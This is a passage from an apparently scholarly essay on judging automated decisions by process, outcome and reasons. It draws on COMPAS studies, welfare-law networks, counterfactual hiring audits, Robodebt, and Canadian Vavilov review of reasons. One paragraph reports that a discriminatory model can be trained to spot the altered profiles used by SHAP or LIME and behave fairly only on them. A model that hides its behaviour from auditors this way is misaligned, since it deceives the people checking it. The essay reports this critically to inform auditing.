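An ordinary network trained on the COMPAS data, with race among its inputs, passed the test with a score of 0.619. But its predicted reoffending rates for Black defendants and everyone else differed by 24 percentage points, while the actual rates in the data differed by 13. Wang and colleagues use this network as a counterexample to the survey approach, because most people object to race as an input, yet a model can receive it without treating similar people of different races differently.

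In a follow-up, *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning*, the team trained networks to pass the test. They added a penalty to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

L = L_CE + α × L_GPF

L_CE is the usual penalty for wrong predictions. L_GPF is the average difference between each person's attributions and those of their closest match in the other group. α, set to 0.5, determines how much this difference counts. Across seven datasets, the average process score rose from 0.158 to 0.917, and the average gap in favourable predictions (or, for COMPAS, unfavourable ones) fell from 19.1 to 12.2 points. Accuracy fell only from 84.4% to 83.5%. On COMPAS, the gap grew from 23.9 to 26.1 points even though the process score rose to 0.982.

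The remaining gaps came from the data. After the team removed information related to the protected trait, networks with a fair process had gaps of at most 5.3 points. The team also found that bias in the data and bias in the process can add up or cancel out. Training a network for equal approval rates made its process favour the disadvantaged group, which offset the other group's advantage in the data.

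Someone who cares mainly about process could take this as evidence that parity requires unfair treatment. But if the data favour one group because of measurement bias, a model that favours the other may be correcting an error, even though it would still fail the process test.

### Accurate networks that missed the law

A model that applies the same wrong rule to everyone would pass a comparison between groups. Where a written law sets the rule, an evaluator can test for this directly. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, did so with small neural networks and a fictional British welfare law that an earlier researcher, Bench-Capon, had invented in 1993. The law pays pensioners to visit a spouse in hospital. The claimant must:

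- be at least 60 if a woman or 65 if a man;
- have paid four of the last five contributions;
- be the patient's spouse;
- not be absent from the UK;
- have no more than about £3,000 in capital;
- live less than 50 miles from the hospital if the patient is staying there, or at least 50 miles away if the patient is an out-patient.

Networks trained on 2,400 artificial claims, each with 12 relevant facts and 52 irrelevant ones, decided about 99% of new claims correctly. They were then tested on claims that met every condition except, in some cases, the one under examination. On the age and distance conditions, they did about as well as a coin toss.

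They could be so accurate because the refused claims in the training data failed about four conditions on average. A network that knew only four of the six conditions could get 98.95% of such claims right. So the team also trained networks on data in which each refused claim failed exactly one condition. These are the accuracies for the simplest network:

| Training data | Ordinary claims | Age test | Distance test |
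|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary claims | 99.0% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
| 50,000 ordinary claims | 99.8% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| 2,400 claims, refusals failing one condition | 96.1% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| 50,000 claims, refusals failing one condition | 99.6% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

Twenty times as much ordinary data helped these networks less than a small set of well-chosen claims. This would matter in a real benefits office, where people who fail four conditions probably seldom apply. The networks did worst on borderline claimants, who fail one condition or only just meet it.

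An experiment with Dutch tort law, which makes people repair damage they wrongfully cause, gave a similar result. Each case consisted of ten yes-or-no facts, so only 1,024 different cases were possible. Networks trained on about a third of them were 98–99% accurate on ordinary tests. The law also requires that the act be imputable to the person, for example because they were at fault. When the act was not imputable, the largest network still usually predicted a duty to repair the damage. Its output averaged 0.875, and the correct output was 0.

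Steging and colleagues recommend first checking that a system is accurate, then asking experts to design cases that isolate each condition, and examining the system's answers. They used artificial data and tiny networks, so the results are weak evidence of how common the problem is in practice. The method also needs an agreed rule, which a benefits agency has but a lender usually doesn't.

Attributions are a poor substitute for such tests. *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, a companion paper by Steging, Renooij and Verheij, examined the same welfare networks with SHAP. For the network trained on 2,400 ordinary claims, SHAP exposed the problem, because gender and patient type were missing from the influential inputs. For the one trained on 50,000, patient type and distance both appeared as influential, even though the network used them incorrectly and got only 64% of the distance cases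 right.

### Proxies and unreliable attributions

Permitted inputs can also stand in for forbidden ones. In 2019, the US housing department proposed protecting housing algorithms from some discrimination claims if they didn't use protected traits or close proxies for them. Xiang and Raji object that leaving these inputs out doesn't show that a protected trait has no causal effect on the decision.

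The matching measure can also miss proxies. Suppose 80% of group B and 20% of group A live in a postcode that lowers an applicant's score by 30 points. Each applicant's closest match probably lives in the same kind of postcode and gets the same deduction, so the model passes. Something like this seems to have happened with COMPAS. A network trained on three inputs, each with a low correlation to race, got a perfect process score of 1.000 but had an 18-point gap in its predictions. The measure did detect a proxy in the synthetic data, but that proxy separated the groups so sharply that there were hardly any close matches.

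One reply is that such a model does treat similar people alike, and the fault lies in letting it use postcode at all. The survey approach is better suited to deciding whether a model should use postcode, especially if respondents hear how it affects each group. But someone first has to compare results across groups to notice that effect.

Attributions are also problematic because the matching measure depends on which attribution method an evaluator chooses (*Algorithmic Fairness*, 2025). Wang and colleagues compared three methods and found that their scores agreed almost perfectly. However, they tested only logistic regression, in which each input has a single fixed weight, which leaves little room for the scores to differ.

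Developers can also manipulate attributions. Popoola and Sheppard cite several demonstrations that a discriminatory model can be made to look fair when examined with SHAP or a similar tool, LIME. Both tools feed the model altered profiles, so a developer can train it to recognise unnatural profiles and avoid discriminating on them. Popoola and Sheppard conclude that after-the-fact explanations can never certify that a process is fair. This is a serious problem for an outside auditor who can only query a model whose owner wants it to pass, but less of a problem for an agency checking its own model in good faith.

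### Auditing one decision at a time

An auditor can avoid attributions by changing the protected facts in a person's file and seeing whether the decision changes. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, turns this idea into a measure:

Δ(x) = s(x) − s(x_P→0)

An audit can compare a candidate's score with the score the same candidate would get if their protected traits, and any close proxies the auditor lists, were those of the advantaged group. It flags the case if the two scores would lead to different decisions. The audit needs only two scores per person, and it can identify an individual victim, which a comparison of groups can't.

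Barach had no access to commercial hiring systems and trained a substitute on census records, treating an income above $50,000 as being selected. The protected traits changed 8.0% of decisions. In 0.9% of all decisions, they turned a selection into a rejection. One rejected candidate scored 28.1 and would have scored 66.3 without the influence of those traits.

The audit also breaks down the difference, in this case attributing 9.83 points to being a woman, 7.16 to being over 40 and 4.52 to belonging to a racial minority. These add up to about 21.5 points, far short of the 38-point difference, because the breakdown comes from a simplified copy of the model. The candidate should trust the flag more than the breakdown.

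Barach reports that reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest shifts would find 55% of harmed candidates, compared with 6% if reviewers chose cases by group. But Barach counts candidates as harmed if the same counterfactual would reverse their rejection, so the comparison doesn't show that the audit finds discrimination as a court or a candidate would understand it.

Proxies limit this method as well. Correcting every flagged decision raised women's selection rate from 7.8% of men's to 44.9%, still well below the 80% that American guidelines use as a rule of thumb. The rest of the gap came through inputs such as education and hours worked. In a second test, on COMPAS data, changing Black defendants' race to White moved their scores by only 1.21 points on average, though the model was 27 percentage points less likely to rate Black defendants low risk than White defendants. This fits the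 finding by Wang and colleagues. On these data, most of the disparity seems to come through inputs such as prior offences.

### The objection from law

Xiang and Raji would consider all these tests too narrow to count as procedural fairness, which in law concerns the whole system around a decision. Suppose a benefits file records a claimant's income wrongly. A model could weigh that figure exactly as the law requires, treat every group alike, pass a counterfactual audit, and still refuse an eligible claimant. The claimant needs notice of the refusal and a chance to correct the file.

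A fair process inside the model doesn't rule out discrimination either. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) disputes Xiang and Raji's account of disparate impact, noting that unequal results can amount to disparate impact even when nobody intended them. An employer whose model passes every test of its inputs and weights may therefore still have to justify the model's results.

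Model tests can still make notice and appeal more useful. Unlike the welfare recipients in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, people refused by a scoring model have no witness to confront, and a hearing may not help them much unless they know which facts lowered their score. Barach similarly argues that a candidate who knows only that an opaque system rejected them has nothing to challenge. An applicant who learns that postcode lowered their score by 24 points can at least check whether the lender has the right address. They can also ask why postcode should count against anyone, which the lender can't answer just by citing its weight in the model.

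## The case for assessing the reasons behind decisions

A lender that has to explain why postcode should count against an applicant might cite repayment records from the area, then argue that neighbours' records are an acceptable ground for refusing a person. Some lawyers and philosophers think evaluators should judge whether such justifications are any good. Their arguments for this rest on different premises, so a reader can accept one and reject another.

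### Reasons bind the decider

Schauer's article "Giving Reasons" (1995) argues that giving a reason commits the person who gives it, because a reason invokes a rule broader than the case at hand. This commitment discourages favouritism, because an officer who wants to refuse a claimant they dislike has to adopt a rule that will also apply to people they like. Schauer returned to reason-giving in *Thinking like a lawyer* (2009).

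The argument needs adjusting for software. A program with a fixed income limit applies it to everyone anyway. But if a language model drafts rulings one at a time, earlier rulings may have no influence on later ones. The agency then has to take on the commitment itself, by finding earlier rulings that rest on the same ground and correcting those that don't match. It can do this only if it keeps its reasons in a searchable form.

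Giving a reason commits an official to it, and a broad reason that suits an easy case may later cover a case nobody foresaw. A careful official therefore has some cause to write narrowly or say little.

### People can contest only the grounds they know

Reasons also let people correct mistakes. As Barach argues about hiring, a person can't challenge a decision without knowing what it was based on.

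*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, describes an American state that used software to decide whether ill people qualified for a paid caregiver. One field on the form asked about foot problems, and an assessor recorded none for one person because they were an amputee. A letter saying only "not eligible" would give this person nothing specific to dispute, but if it cited the absence of foot problems, they could easily explain the mistake.

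The legal scholar Katherine Strandburg argues that the law requires officials to give reasons precisely because people are inscrutable and prone to bias and error. The chapter uses her point to answer the objection that human decision-makers are opaque too. It adds that machine learning mostly replaces bureaucracies, which already had rules, records and ways to challenge a decision, so comparing it with a single human mind sets the standard too low.

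Knowing the reason for a decision is not enough if nobody has the authority to change the result. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, observes that governments have often used automated systems to accuse people of welfare fraud based on flawed data, with no chance to appeal. In the Netherlands, a scandal over one such system led the prime minister and the cabinet to resign.

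### Public power needs reasons that people can accept

Reuben Binns starts with a disagreement over whether a statistical pattern is a good basis for investigating someone. Some people think it is, while others think it is wrong to suspect a person because of what similar people have done. Both views are reasonable, yet everyone has to live under the same rules. Political philosophers have long debated this problem, and Binns applies one of their answers, public reason, to algorithms. Roughly, people who hold power over others must justify its use by considerations that all reasonable people could accept, whatever their religion or private morality. An agency that decides claims by software is still using that power, so it owes claimants such a justification.

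A benefits office could defend an income limit with public reasons, because people of any outlook can see why a limited budget should go to those with the least. It would struggle to defend a rule that penalises unmarried parents because a minister disapproves of them. But requiring public reasons is more useful for excluding bad reasons than for choosing between acceptable ones. If an office flags more innocent people to catch more fraud, both the office and its critics can give public reasons for their positions.

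The argument also fits public bodies better than private firms. The legitimacy chapter notes that the law often leaves companies free to make poorly reasoned or arbitrary decisions, on the theory that companies that do so will lose out to competitors. It argues that firms still owe people good reasons when the stakes are high, out of respect for their interests. This seems right for credit and jobs, especially when many firms buy the same score, so an applicant with a bad one can't escape it by going elsewhere.

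### Equal rates cannot make a system legitimate

The same chapter argues that the question of legitimacy comes before any comparison of groups. Legitimacy here means whether it is morally justifiable to use an automated method for a given purpose at all. If a government uses facial analysis to oppress people, making the software equally accurate for every race doesn't help them.

The chapter uses Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman's distinction between two kinds of arbitrary decision. A decision-maker can apply a rule inconsistently, or consistently apply a rule that has no good reason behind it. A coach who always picks runners by the colour of their sneakers is arbitrary in the second way. If the coach's preferred colour is equally popular among Black and White runners, the coach still satisfies demographic parity.

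Narayanan asks readers to imagine that ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS. People could still object to jailing defendants for crimes they haven't committed, or to using a score that defendants can't understand or challenge. In a real case, journalists found that Retorio, a hiring tool that assesses people on video, gave the same video a much higher score after they digitally added a bookshelf or glasses. Vendors of hiring tools advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of none that has let independent auditors test whether the scores predict job performance. An applicant who gets a lower score for sitting in front of a bare wall has good reason to complain, even if this lowers scores equally in every group.

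Narayanan concludes that the algorithmic fairness movement has prevented little harm. This may understate the movement's effect, since in the same essay he credits public scrutiny with some successes, including Amazon's decision to scrap a gender-biased résumé screener.

These examples mostly concern the reasons for a rule, which an evaluator can't always find by reading individual rulings. If programmers coded a written rule, the evaluator can compare each ruling with it. If a model has learned to imitate past human judgments or to find patterns in data, nobody wrote a rule, and the only reason available may be that the pattern predicts well. The evaluator then needs evidence that the pattern does predict well, and an argument that prediction is a proper basis for this kind of decision.

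### Choosing a statistic requires a view about reasons

Even people who prefer to compare results need to know what would justify a difference between them. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023), in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, express this as a condition that any fair but imperfect procedure must meet:

E(U | g, j) = E(U | g′, j), for all groups g and g′ and every value j

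U is the benefit or harm a person receives, and E is its average. J is whatever justifies giving people unequal amounts, such as need or merit, and j is a particular level of it. The groups are ones that matter socially, such as races. People with the same level of J should therefore receive the same benefit or harm on average, whatever their group.

In an example the paper adapts, an algorithm grades papers by 303 Muslim and 303 Buddhist students. It gives an A to 300 of the Muslim students and three of the Buddhist students, and everyone else gets a B. In both groups, two-thirds of the As and two-thirds of the Bs are correct, so the grades are equally reliable. But of the papers that deserve an A, 200 out of 201 by Muslim students receive one, compared with two out of 102 by Buddhist students. If the quality of a paper is what justifies its grade, the second comparison is the one that matters,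 and the algorithm is badly unfair.

The right fairness measure depends on the purpose of the decision. When a city gives families cash to keep children in school, a payment is justified because the child would otherwise leave. The evaluator should therefore compare children with the same need, which leads to equalized odds. When a company advises amateur drivers on whether they can safely race, the harm happens on the track, so drivers who get the same advice should face the same risk. This leads to equal predictive value.

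Loi and colleagues offer their principle as a necessary condition of fairness, not a complete account of it. The principle still compares groups, so a defender of outcome tests can accept it and continue to measure outcomes by group. But it rules out choosing a statistic before considering the reasons.

*Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination* (Hinsch, 2026) separates procedural fairness from distributive justice. Procedural fairness requires a legitimate purpose and equal treatment, while distributive justice requires proportionate burdens on individuals and a just overall distribution in society. On this account, a scoring model is procedurally unfair if its scores don't give an adequate reason for treating people differently.

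Hinsch proposes a statistical test for equal treatment, which a model passes if its predictive values are equal across groups. Hinsch argues that deciders have to act on what they know. A bank knows an applicant's score but not whether the applicant will repay, so on this view fairness depends on whether the score is equally reliable for everyone. False positive rates, by contrast, are calculated among people who turn out to be harmless, and the decider can't yet know who they are. Hinsch gives the example of an airline passenger who knows he isn't carrying a bomb. The security staff don't know this, and Hinsch denies that they must always treat him according to what he knows about himself.

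This is a good account of what the staff have reason to believe, but Loi and colleagues seem right that it can't settle which measure matters in every case. An eligible claimant's entitlement depends on the facts, even if the office has them wrong. The passenger's private knowledge is also a reason to tell people what they are suspected of, so that they can supply the missing evidence.

Hinsch's test of equal treatment also permits reasons that many people would reject. If gender predicted repayment, a lender might pass the test while counting being a woman against an applicant, even though gender doesn't cause anyone to default. Public reason requires that the applicant could reasonably accept the reason for refusing *her*, and it is doubtful that she could accept this one.

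### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how a system can fail because the reasons for its decisions are bad, whichever groups it affects. Between 2015 and 2019, the government's welfare agency compared the earnings that benefit recipients had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the figures didn't match and the recipient didn't supply payslips or similar records, software divided the annual income by 26, treated the result as the person's earnings in every fortnight, and calculated a debt on that basis.

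A student might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the tax year, or A$26,000, then stop working and claim benefits for the other half. Averaging spreads this income across all 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each. The software would then count A$13,000 as undeclared earnings from the time on benefits, although every report was accurate.

The law based entitlement on what people earned in each fortnight, and an annual average can't establish that for someone with irregular work. In November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, the Federal Court declared with the government's consent that the information behind her debt could not support the conclusion that she owed it. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved a class-action settlement in 2021, he put the unlawful debts at no less than A$1.76 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. A royal commission reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither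 fair nor legal". It also found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation.

Equalising the debts between men and women, or between ethnic groups, would not have given any debt a lawful basis, and neither would accuracy alone. Some recipients may really have been overpaid, and an average could by luck come close to the right amount, but that would not have proved the debt. A check on process might have found that recipients received notice and a chance to respond, while missing that the agency had never established the debt and was asking them to disprove it with payslips that could be years old.

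Checking a sample of debts against payslips would also have exposed the problem, but only to a checker who knew that the law counts actual fortnightly earnings. Anyone who knew that could have rejected the calculation without a sample.

### Do people value procedure for itself?

The argument from public reason implies that a person deserves a justification even when the decision is right. Under the arguments from commitment and contestation, reasons are largely a means to better decisions, and on those grounds alone a sufficiently accurate system would hardly need them.

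Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, tested which view fits people's preferences. They showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and asked which one in each pair they would rather be judged by. The systems varied at random in who decided, which of four safeguards they offered, and what share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%).

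If people want an appeal only because it corrects errors, they should want it more when errors are common. An appeal that reversed half of all wrongful rejections would rescue five in every 100 qualified applicants at the lowest error rate and 15 at the highest. These are the results, in percentage points:

| Feature | Increase in the chance that people choose the system | Change in that increase as errors rise from 10% to 30% |
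|---|---|---|
| A human makes the final decision | 27.2 | −4.6 |
| Human review after a rejection | 15.6 | +0.1 |
| Option of a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 | +0.5 |
| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 | +1.0 |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 | +1.2 |

Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% raised the chance by 28.5 points, about as much as involving a human. The bias audit, the only feature in the table that concerns groups, had the smallest effect.

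A small, statistically insignificant change could mean that a study has too little data. The researchers therefore decided in advance to treat a change of up to five points in either direction as negligible, and tested whether the plausible range for each change fell within that limit. For the appeal, the range was −2.0 to +2.2 points. The ranges for the early human option, the explanation and the audit also fell within the limit. The range for human involvement, −6.7 to −2.5, did not, but the change was in the opposite direction from the one that error correction predicts. That change was not significant under a different statistical model, so the researchers don't conclude that people value human involvement less when errors are common.

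This is evidence against the simple idea that people value procedure only for the errors it fixes, but it doesn't prove that they value procedure for itself. The researchers point out that applicants may trust an appeal less when the system makes many mistakes, which could cancel out their greater need for it. Respondents may also have counted attractive features without working out how they interact. The choices were hypothetical, and the safeguards required no time or effort from applicants. Respondents read a promise of a "meaningful explanation" but didn't see one, so the study measured how much people like the promise of reasons.

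An earlier experiment gives more support to the error-correction view. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, asked 1,710 Americans to rate the fairness of a fictional case in which either a human judge or an algorithm ruled against a man. They rated the algorithm 0.47 points lower on a seven-point scale. A hearing raised ratings by 0.30 points, and an understandable decision process raised them by 0.31. In an exploratory analysis, beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness explained more of the gap between judge and algorithm than beliefs about whether the man had a voice. People may well care about both, but neither experiment can show how much weight they give to each.

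### Why perceived fairness is not fairness

Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, tested written reasons more directly. They showed 4,250 people in Germany official letters about a refugee's request to move, a daycare place and a university application. Some letters came from a human official, and others stated that the decision was fully automated. One version gave only the decision, and the others added different kinds of reasons. In the daycare case, the least detailed reason stated only that the office had followed the applicable regulations, while the most detailed explained that the chosen centres had no free places.

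This table shows how much each kind of reason raised fairness ratings on a seven-point scale, compared with a letter that gave none:

| What the letter added | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| A mention of the applicable regulations | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| The general criteria | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| The criteria and what would have changed the result | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| The criteria and how they led to this result | +0.82 | +1.22 |

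Reasons about the individual case helped most, and they helped automated decisions more than human ones. When letters gave either kind of individual reason, the gap between human and automated decisions was about 0.2 points, less than half the gap with the other letters.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants agencies to explain themselves, but the first row shows that a sentence that told the applicant nothing still made the decision seem fairer. When a human had made the decision in the university case, the empty sentence did about as well as individual reasons and better than a statement of the actual criteria. Henning and Langenbach suggest that agencies can benefit from even such minimal reasons. This is true if the aim is to get people to accept decisions, but an agency could also use such reasons to make an unjustified refusal easier to accept.

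Ratings of a process can also depend on whether people like its result. In *Legal Affiliates' Views on Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Kleanthous and Kasinidou (2025) showed 150 law students and young lawyers three versions of a story in which a system divides $50,000 between two loan applicants. The applicants differed only in race and repayment record, and the system considered the same factors each time. It split the money equally, divided it in proportion to repayment rates, or gave it all to one person. Despite their legal training, participants rated the fairness of the process significantly differently between the versions, though some may have reasonably inferred that a different division meant a different rule.

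Ratings like these can't show whether a justification is sound, because that depends on the law and the details in the case file, which survey respondents usually don't know. A Robodebt notice with a clear, personal explanation of the averaging calculation might have scored well in an experiment like this one, but the debt would still have been unlawful.

### The cost of reasons, and the patterns they miss

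Spending five minutes reviewing the reasons for each of 100,000 refusals would take more than 8,300 hours, or about a year of full-time work for five people. Language models have made reasons easy to write, but someone still has to compare them with the case file. Henning and Langenbach add that fuller reasons are technically harder to generate, and some jurisdictions exempt automated decisions from a duty to give reasons that would otherwise apply.

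Agencies can limit the work involved by giving fuller reasons when more is at stake, and evaluators can read a sample. Automation also makes legal review easier. Robodebt applied the same calculation to hundreds of thousands of people, so one careful comparison of that calculation with the statute would have covered them all. The work of checking facts is harder to reduce, because every claimant's payslips are different.

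A more serious objection, which Hinsch accepts, is that the overall pattern of decisions can be unjust even when each one has a good reason. Women's small share of senior management could be objectionable even if every hiring decision were free of bias, partly because executives make decisions that affect everyone and their interests tend to differ by group. Hinsch declines to call this unfair to women as a group, because that would mean a group can be treated unfairly when none of its members has been.

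Even comparing groups within one system misses some patterns. Narayanan notes that employers use automated video interviews and screening games mainly for low-paid work, such as retail and call-centre jobs, and rarely to hire the psychologists and engineers who build them. The indignity of performing for a machine therefore falls mostly on poorer people, even if each tool treats all its applicants alike.

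Someone who favours assessing reasons can respond by asking for a justification of the rule itself, as well as of each decision made under it. An agency can explain why its income limit counts a kind of income that is common in one group, and an employer can explain why only call-centre applicants have to play the game. But somebody has to notice the pattern first, and that usually requires comparing outcomes across groups.

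## The parts of a legal justification and how each can be tested

Two readers who agree that a ruling is badly reasoned may mean different things. One may think the official misread the statute, and the other that the official overlooked a payslip. Anyone assessing many rulings has to separate these faults, because finding each one takes different knowledge and documents.

### Six parts of a justification

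Suppose a benefits office refuses a claim because the claimant earned too much in May. A complete justification would contain:

- the legal rule: nobody who earns more than £2,000 in a month can receive the benefit for that month;
- an interpretation of the rule: "earns" includes overtime pay;
- findings of fact: the claimant earned £2,300 in May, including £400 of overtime;
- evidence for each finding: the May payslip;
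- an inference from the facts to the conclusion: £2,300 is more than £2,000, so the office must refuse the claim for May;
- an answer to the claimant's argument: the overtime was a one-off, but the rule treats each month separately.

The interpretation decides this case, since without overtime the claimant earned only £1,900. A short refusal letter could easily leave it out.

Most legal rules attach a consequence to a set of conditions, and an evaluator can separate the two to see which findings to look for. For *ANNOTARES*, Schwarz and Strötgen (2026) had people mark conditions and consequences in 539 sentences from German statutes, and the annotators largely agreed (about 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement). A grant needs a finding on every condition, but a justified refusal can be short because one unmet condition is enough. Under the fictional welfare law that Steging and colleagues taught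 their networks, an official needs six findings to pay a claim and only one to reject it.

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin proposed a more general scheme in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). An argument moves from data to a claim, and a warrant justifies that step. Backing supports the warrant, a qualifier such as "presumably" shows how firm the claim is, and a rebuttal is a circumstance in which the claim would fail. In the benefits example, the claimant's income is the data, the £2,000 limit is the warrant, the statute is its backing and the refusal is the claim. A rebuttal might be that part of the May pay was compensation for an injury, if the law exempts such compensation.

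Toulmin's scheme is useful mainly because it makes people state the warrant. An official who writes "she waited a year to apply for asylum, so she isn't afraid" assumes that frightened people apply quickly, and that assumption needs its own backing. But the scheme covers only one step at a time, and a real ruling is a chain of steps. The claimant's income, for example, is data for the refusal and also a claim that depends on the payslip.

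Legal theorists, following the Polish scholar Jerzy Wróblewski, test the whole chain of reasoning for internal and external justification. A decision is internally justified if its conclusion follows from its premises, and externally justified if those premises have adequate support. The argument "Nobody born on a Tuesday can receive this benefit, and she was born on a Tuesday, so she can't receive it" is internally justified but lacks external justification, because no law contains that rule.

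A reader can check internal justification from the ruling alone, and software may be able to do much of the checking. To check external justification, the reader also needs the statute, earlier cases and the claimant's file. The external check deserves most of the attention when a language model drafts the ruling, because the model can easily produce an orderly argument from false premises.

### How Canadian courts test reasons

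Courts in Canada already apply a test that covers all six parts. In *Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration) v. Vavilov* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada explained how judges should review decisions by officials and tribunals. Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to Russian spies living there under false identities. People born in Canada are normally citizens, but the law excludes children of a foreign government's diplomats and of its other representatives or employees in Canada. The registrar of citizenship, a human official, decided that this exclusion covered children of spies and cancelled Vavilov's citizenship certificate. The Court found the decision unreasonable because the registrar had not dealt with strong signs, many of which Vavilov had pointed out, that the exclusion applied only to children of people with diplomatic privileges and immunities.

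According to the Supreme Court of Canada's *Case in Brief*, a reasonable decision rests on a logical chain of reasoning and makes sense in light of the law and the facts. The result must be defensible and, if the law requires reasons, the reasons given must justify it. Judges should not normally replace a flawed rationale with a better one. Anyone who uses a language model to evaluate rulings should follow the same rule, since the model could probably generate a plausible rationale for almost any refusal.

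The Court describes two types of fundamental flaw. One is a failure of logic within the reasons:

- The reasons contain no rational chain of analysis, or the conclusion doesn't follow from it.
- A reader can't tell how the official reasoned on a critical point.
- The official argues in a circle, poses a false dilemma, generalises without foundation or starts from an absurd premise.

Officials who repeat the statute, summarise the arguments and then announce a result rarely pass this part of the test because they leave out the analysis.

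The other type is a decision that the law or the facts make untenable. The official may have:

- gone beyond the powers that the statute gives, or ignored other relevant law;
- read a provision in a way that its text, context and purpose don't support, or worked backwards from a desired result;
- departed without explanation from a binding court ruling or the agency's own long-standing practice;
- misunderstood important evidence or failed to account for it;
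- left the person's central arguments unanswered;
- failed to address severe consequences for the person, such as a threat to their life or livelihood.

These types match internal and external justification only loosely. For instance, the Court treats an unfounded generalisation as a failure of logic, though it is a premise without support. The Court adds that judges need not sort flaws into one type or the other.

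The test is deliberately lenient. The person challenging the decision has to show that it is unreasonable, and a minor error is not enough. Judges normally leave the weighing of evidence to the official, who need not answer every argument. The Court rejects a "line-by-line treasure hunt for error" and says that its list of considerations is not a checklist. An evaluator who scored rulings by counting defects would therefore be applying a different test. Because one unsupported finding can make a ruling unreasonable when five minor errors may not, the evaluator also has to record whether a defect undermines the result.

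Two of the nine judges thought even this was too strict. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's summary, they wanted more deference to officials and feared that judges would replace experts' decisions with their own. Evaluators face the same temptation, since someone who dislikes a refusal can usually find an argument that the official didn't answer. The case for deference seems weaker when software wrote the reasons and the expert spent three minutes checking them.

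When a decision comes without reasons and the record doesn't reveal any, the Court accepts that judges will probably have to concentrate on the outcome. An evaluator given a credit score with no explanation is in much the same position.

### Taking apart a refusal

In this invented case, an Iranian woman asks for asylum in Canada. She says that police detained and beat her for handing out leaflets for a banned party, and that she fears worse if she returns. A human official accepts that she belongs to the party but refuses her claim. These are the steps of the refusal:

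1. A refugee is someone with a well-founded fear of persecution for a reason such as political opinion.
2. A fear is well founded only if the person has already suffered persecution.
3. The claimant told border staff that police detained her in April, but she said at the hearing that it was March.
4. The detention therefore never happened.
5. The claimant has not suffered persecution, so she is not a refugee.

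The file also contains a letter from a clinic that treated her for bruised ribs the day after she says police released her. Her lawyer argued that she had named the same Iranian month, Farvardin, both times. Farvardin runs from about 21 March to 20 April, and two interpreters had converted it differently.

| Part | Where it appears | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Step 1 | Sound |
| Interpretation | Step 2 | Wrong, because the definition concerns danger on return, and past persecution is only evidence of that danger |
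| Evidence | Step 3 | Accurate but incomplete, because the official never mentions the clinic's letter |
| Finding of fact | Step 4 | Unsupported, because people can misremember the month of a real event |
| Inference to the conclusion | Step 5 | Valid if the earlier steps are right and she reports no other persecution |
| Answer to arguments | Nowhere | Missing, although the lawyer had explained the only discrepancy |

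Someone who checked only whether the conclusion follows from the premises would accept step 5. A reader who knows refugee law would see a problem with step 2. But the official mentions neither the clinic's letter nor the lawyer's argument, so no one could detect these omissions from the ruling alone, or from a dataset of rulings without case files.

The refusal would be unjustified even if the official had dealt properly with the date and the letter and still found, for good reasons, that police never detained her. Step 2 would still be wrong, because a member of a banned party can be in danger without a previous arrest. The official would have to ask what is likely to happen to her in Iran, which none of the steps addresses.

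A court applying *Vavilov* would probably set the refusal aside and send the claim back. The official might then refuse it again, for instance because reliable reports show that the authorities leave ordinary party members alone. So finding bad reasons for a refusal doesn't prove that the claimant is a refugee. A doubtful judgment also doesn't always make a decision unreasonable. If the official had considered the letter and given it little weight because it didn't say what caused the bruises, a court would normally accept that, even if the judge found the letter convincing.

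### Comparing a decision with earlier ones

Claimants can also reasonably complain that the same office granted a similar claim last year. To test this complaint, an evaluator needs a way to decide when an earlier case is similar enough to matter. Researchers in AI and law often describe cases by their factors, which are fact patterns that favor one side in a given type of case. *AI & Law models of case-based reasoning and their applications* (Prakken, 2025) describes factors as tentative reasons for or against a conclusion that are useful where the law gives no clear rule. Decision-makers weigh them in particular cases, which then become precedents.

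*Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025) defines a case as a pair (F, o), where F is the set of factors present and o is the winning side. Each factor favours one side. The philosopher John Horty's reason model, from 2011, also records *why* that side won. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) restates it, and in slightly simplified notation it works like this:

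- A case is a triple (F, R, o). The reason R contains the factors in F on which the decision-maker relied, all of which favour the winner.
- Let L be the factors in F that favour the loser. The decision implies that R outweighs L, written R > L. More generally, Y > Z for any set Y of factors favouring the winner that contains R, and any set Z that contains only factors from L.
- A collection of cases is inconsistent if it implies both Y > Z and Z > Y for some pair of sets.
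- A new decision respects precedent if adding it to a consistent collection leaves the collection consistent.

Suppose an earlier asylum claim had a detailed account (a) and a medical report (m) in its favour, and late filing (l) against it. An official granted the claim because of the account and the report, which implies {a, m} > {l}. The table shows some possible decisions on new claims, each considered separately. One claim also has a contradictory document (c), such as a passport stamp indicating that the claimant was abroad on the day of the alleged arrest.

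| Factors in the new claim | Decision and reason | What it implies | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, m, l | Refuse because of l | {l} > {a, m} | No |
| a, m, l, c | Refuse because of c | {c} > {a, m} | Yes |
| a, m, l, c | Refuse because of l | {l} > {a, m} | No |
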